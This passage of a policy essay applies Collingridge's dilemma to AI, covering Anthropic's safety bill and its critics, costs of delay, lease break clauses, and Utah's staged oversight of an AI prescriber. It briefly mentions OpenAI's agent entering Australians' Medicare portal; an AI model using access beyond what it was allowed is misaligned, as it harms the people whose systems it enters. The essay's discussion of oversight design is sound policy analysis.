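The arithmetic supports him if the law covers everyone. Suppose assessments and audits cost $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup with sales of $10 million. Exempting small developers would spare them this expense, but VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter.

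The law also needs a lasting definition of a frontier model. Anthropic's October draft set the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations during training, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks warned that this would eventually cover much smaller companies. A startup that uses a tenth of that amount today and triples it every year would pass the threshold in just over two years, even if the leading companies were far ahead by then. New York's RAISE Act instead covers large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers. That protects startups but could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

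Other critics want regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should police themselves and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

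The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement in November that describes Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web (November 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including some who want AI to develop faster.

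Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but considers Anthropic's standard far too low. He also notes that Anthropic's success encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Häggström compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop.

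These objections are separate, because Anthropic's reasons for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule would help. Whether outsiders can verify the company's safety practices matters more than why Amodei, its chief executive, wants them to. His plan would at least give them access to the company.

### What delay could cost

If AI helps doctors find better treatments, people can die because of delays. Amodei (2026) makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* about his father, who died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure.

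Suppose future AI would prevent 3 million deaths a year, and a law delays this by four months. The delay results in a million deaths. But if the law lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by more than 0.1 percentage points, it prevents more deaths than it causes on average. People who think such a disaster is very unlikely will oppose the delay, while those who put the chance at several percent will want a longer one. The calculation cannot resolve this disagreement, which is a form of Croy's objection to Collingridge.

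The 60 to 90 day wait would probably cause fewer deaths than this, because hospitals could use the new model immediately and only the benefits of later models would be delayed. A general halt would cause more, and so would a ban on releasing models that had already passed their tests.

Lost income works the same way. If AI added 1 percent a year to the income of a $30 trillion economy, a four-month delay would cost $100 billion. Some of this loss would be temporary, but a company with large debts might fail before the income arrived.

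The national advantage at stake is easier to measure. In early December, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind closed American ones. A 90-day wait would use up nearly all of that lead if it slowed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not slow down. However, the forecasters expect a shorter delay for automated AI research, and the gap between public models is weak evidence about what companies have not released.

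Amodei thinks the United States can exercise some caution if it also limits China's access to advanced chips. He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. A national law could provide a few extra months for safety work, but if society needs years, it also needs an agreement with China.

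### Contracts, buildings and software that keep options open

Companies can make many of their own decisions easier to correct without waiting for a law or a treaty. For example, they can order chips in batches and confirm each batch separately, or put a break clause in a lease.

Suppose a company rents a data centre for 15 years at $100 million a year. For an extra 4 percent a year, the landlord offers a clause that lets the company leave after five years for a fee of $100 million. If it leaves then, it pays $620 million in total instead of $1.5 billion. If it stays, the clause has cost it $60 million. Ignoring interest and subletting, the clause is worth buying if the company's chance of leaving is above about 6 percent.

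The clause only moves part of the loss to the landlord, who still has an empty building. An owner could reduce the total loss by making the building reusable, with cooling and wiring that also suit ordinary servers and a site near other large users of electricity. If this adds $350 million to the cost of a campus and makes its buildings worth $2 billion more to other users, it pays for itself when the chance of needing to convert them is above 17.5 percent.

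Software can be reusable too. An interface that accepts several models cuts the cost of changing supplier, as the invented insurer's gateway did. The insurer could also send a small share of real claims to the second model every day to check that it still works, since an unused backup can fail without anyone noticing. But the interface would not help the insurer work without AI.

For that, the insurer needs to rehearse working without AI. Before it had AI, its 150 handlers each settled about eight claims a working day. The remaining 50 could at best settle about 400 of the 1,200 claims that arrive each day, if they had kept their skills and did nothing else. A ten-day outage would leave 8,000 claims unpaid. One day a month without AI would show managers whether 400 was realistic and give handlers some practice. The AI could clear the backlog the next day, so a rehearsal would do much less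 harm than discovering the problem during a real outage.

### Staged deployment in Utah

A regulator can also let people rely on a system gradually. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

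| Patients | What the physician does | If the AI prescribes the wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it before the patient uses it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may use it until the review |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Most patients' prescriptions get no review |

In Collingridge's terms, the unit size is one prescription and the control cost is low. Patients can still see a doctor, so Utah could end the pilot without leaving anyone untreated. That would change if doctors stopped accepting acne patients because the AI was cheaper.

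The early stages are good at finding common mistakes. If 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong and the physician recognises every error, there is a 63 percent chance of finding at least one in the first 100 prescriptions and a 99 percent chance in the first 500. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the chances fall to 10 and 39 percent, so a rare fault could reach the last stage unnoticed. If the AI then treats 300 patients a week and the physician checks 30 of them, the physician will see such an error about once every 33 weeks.

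The stages also depend on the number of patients, not on time. At 300 patients a week, the AI would reach its 500th patient in under two weeks, but acne treatments often take six weeks or more to work. Oversight would loosen before anyone knew whether the first patients had improved. A minimum length for each stage would fix this, as would follow-up appointments before the next stage begins. Returning to the first stage after any large change to the model would also make sense, because the earlier reviews would be evidence about a different system.

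A doctor who sees only what the AI saw may make the same mistake. For example, doctors advise against some acne creams during pregnancy, but neither the AI nor the reviewing doctor can account for a pregnancy the patient hasn't mentioned. Having a doctor occasionally examine a patient from scratch would catch errors that a review of the records cannot.

### Who wants flexibility, and who decides

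Collingridge seemed to think people would avoid inflexible technologies once they recognised them. Brian Martin, then at the Australian National University, objected in 1984 that governments had wanted nuclear power partly because of the features that made it inflexible. Large, expensive plants suited central control, and their complexity guaranteed work for nuclear experts and administrators.

AI appeals to sellers for similar reasons. A customer who cannot easily leave provides reliable income, and a $20 billion campus is hard for a smaller rival to match. Sellers will therefore probably not offer break clauses or easy ways to switch unless customers or regulators insist. Government buyers could insist, since they are large customers and have to keep public services running.

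Martin's criticism applies to regulation too. A government might want the power to block training because it gives officials leverage over a few important companies, and a company might welcome costly checks because they keep competitors out. Amodei's demand for a defined process addresses the first danger. Lawmakers could address the second by charging large developers a fee to pay for small developers' tests.

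Genus and Stirling ask who gets to decide. Collingridge wanted different interest groups to share power, each with a veto, but they point out that he did not explain how to determine who is affected, or how weaker groups could influence the result. Amodei's plan leaves a similar gap. His agency would hear from AI companies and expert evaluators, but the consequences would also fall on patients waiting for treatments, workers whose jobs may change, and people in other countries who have no vote on American law, such as the Australians whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent entered.

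Voters already have some say over data centres, but much less over what companies train in them. According to Parekh, governors who campaigned on tougher rules for data centres won in several states in November.

Giving every affected group a veto would not always keep options open. If each group can block a new power line or a 30-year contract, companies will have to proceed in smaller steps, as Collingridge wanted. But mistakes become harder to undo if each group can also block corrections. A sensible rule might require wide agreement to start something irreversible but let one accountable body stop it temporarily, with a right of appeal.

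### Rules that should be hard to repeal

Some entrenchment is useful, because a safety rule protects people only if a company or government cannot drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause were easy to correct in Collingridge's sense, so the company could abandon them in February. A law would have been harder to change, and rivals could have counted on Anthropic obeying it.

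Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states can add stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. One vote in Congress could then weaken the federal rules but would leave stricter state laws and the courts in place. However, developers may have to follow many different sets of rules, which again costs small companies more.

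A rule can also entrench a mistake. Genus and Stirling describe how one leading scientist's findings in the 1930s determined an official limit for safe lead exposure that turned out to be wrong. An AI agency that relied on a few companies' experts could make a similar error about a capability threshold, and a law that was hard to repeal would keep that error in place.

Lawmakers can reduce this danger by making the duty permanent and the threshold easy to revise. Congress could, for example, require outside tests of every frontier model and tell an agency to reconsider the 10²⁵ threshold every year and publish its reasons. It could let the agency tighten a rule immediately but require public comment before loosening one. The 2025 letter against superintelligence similarly calls for a ban that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong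 public support for doing so.
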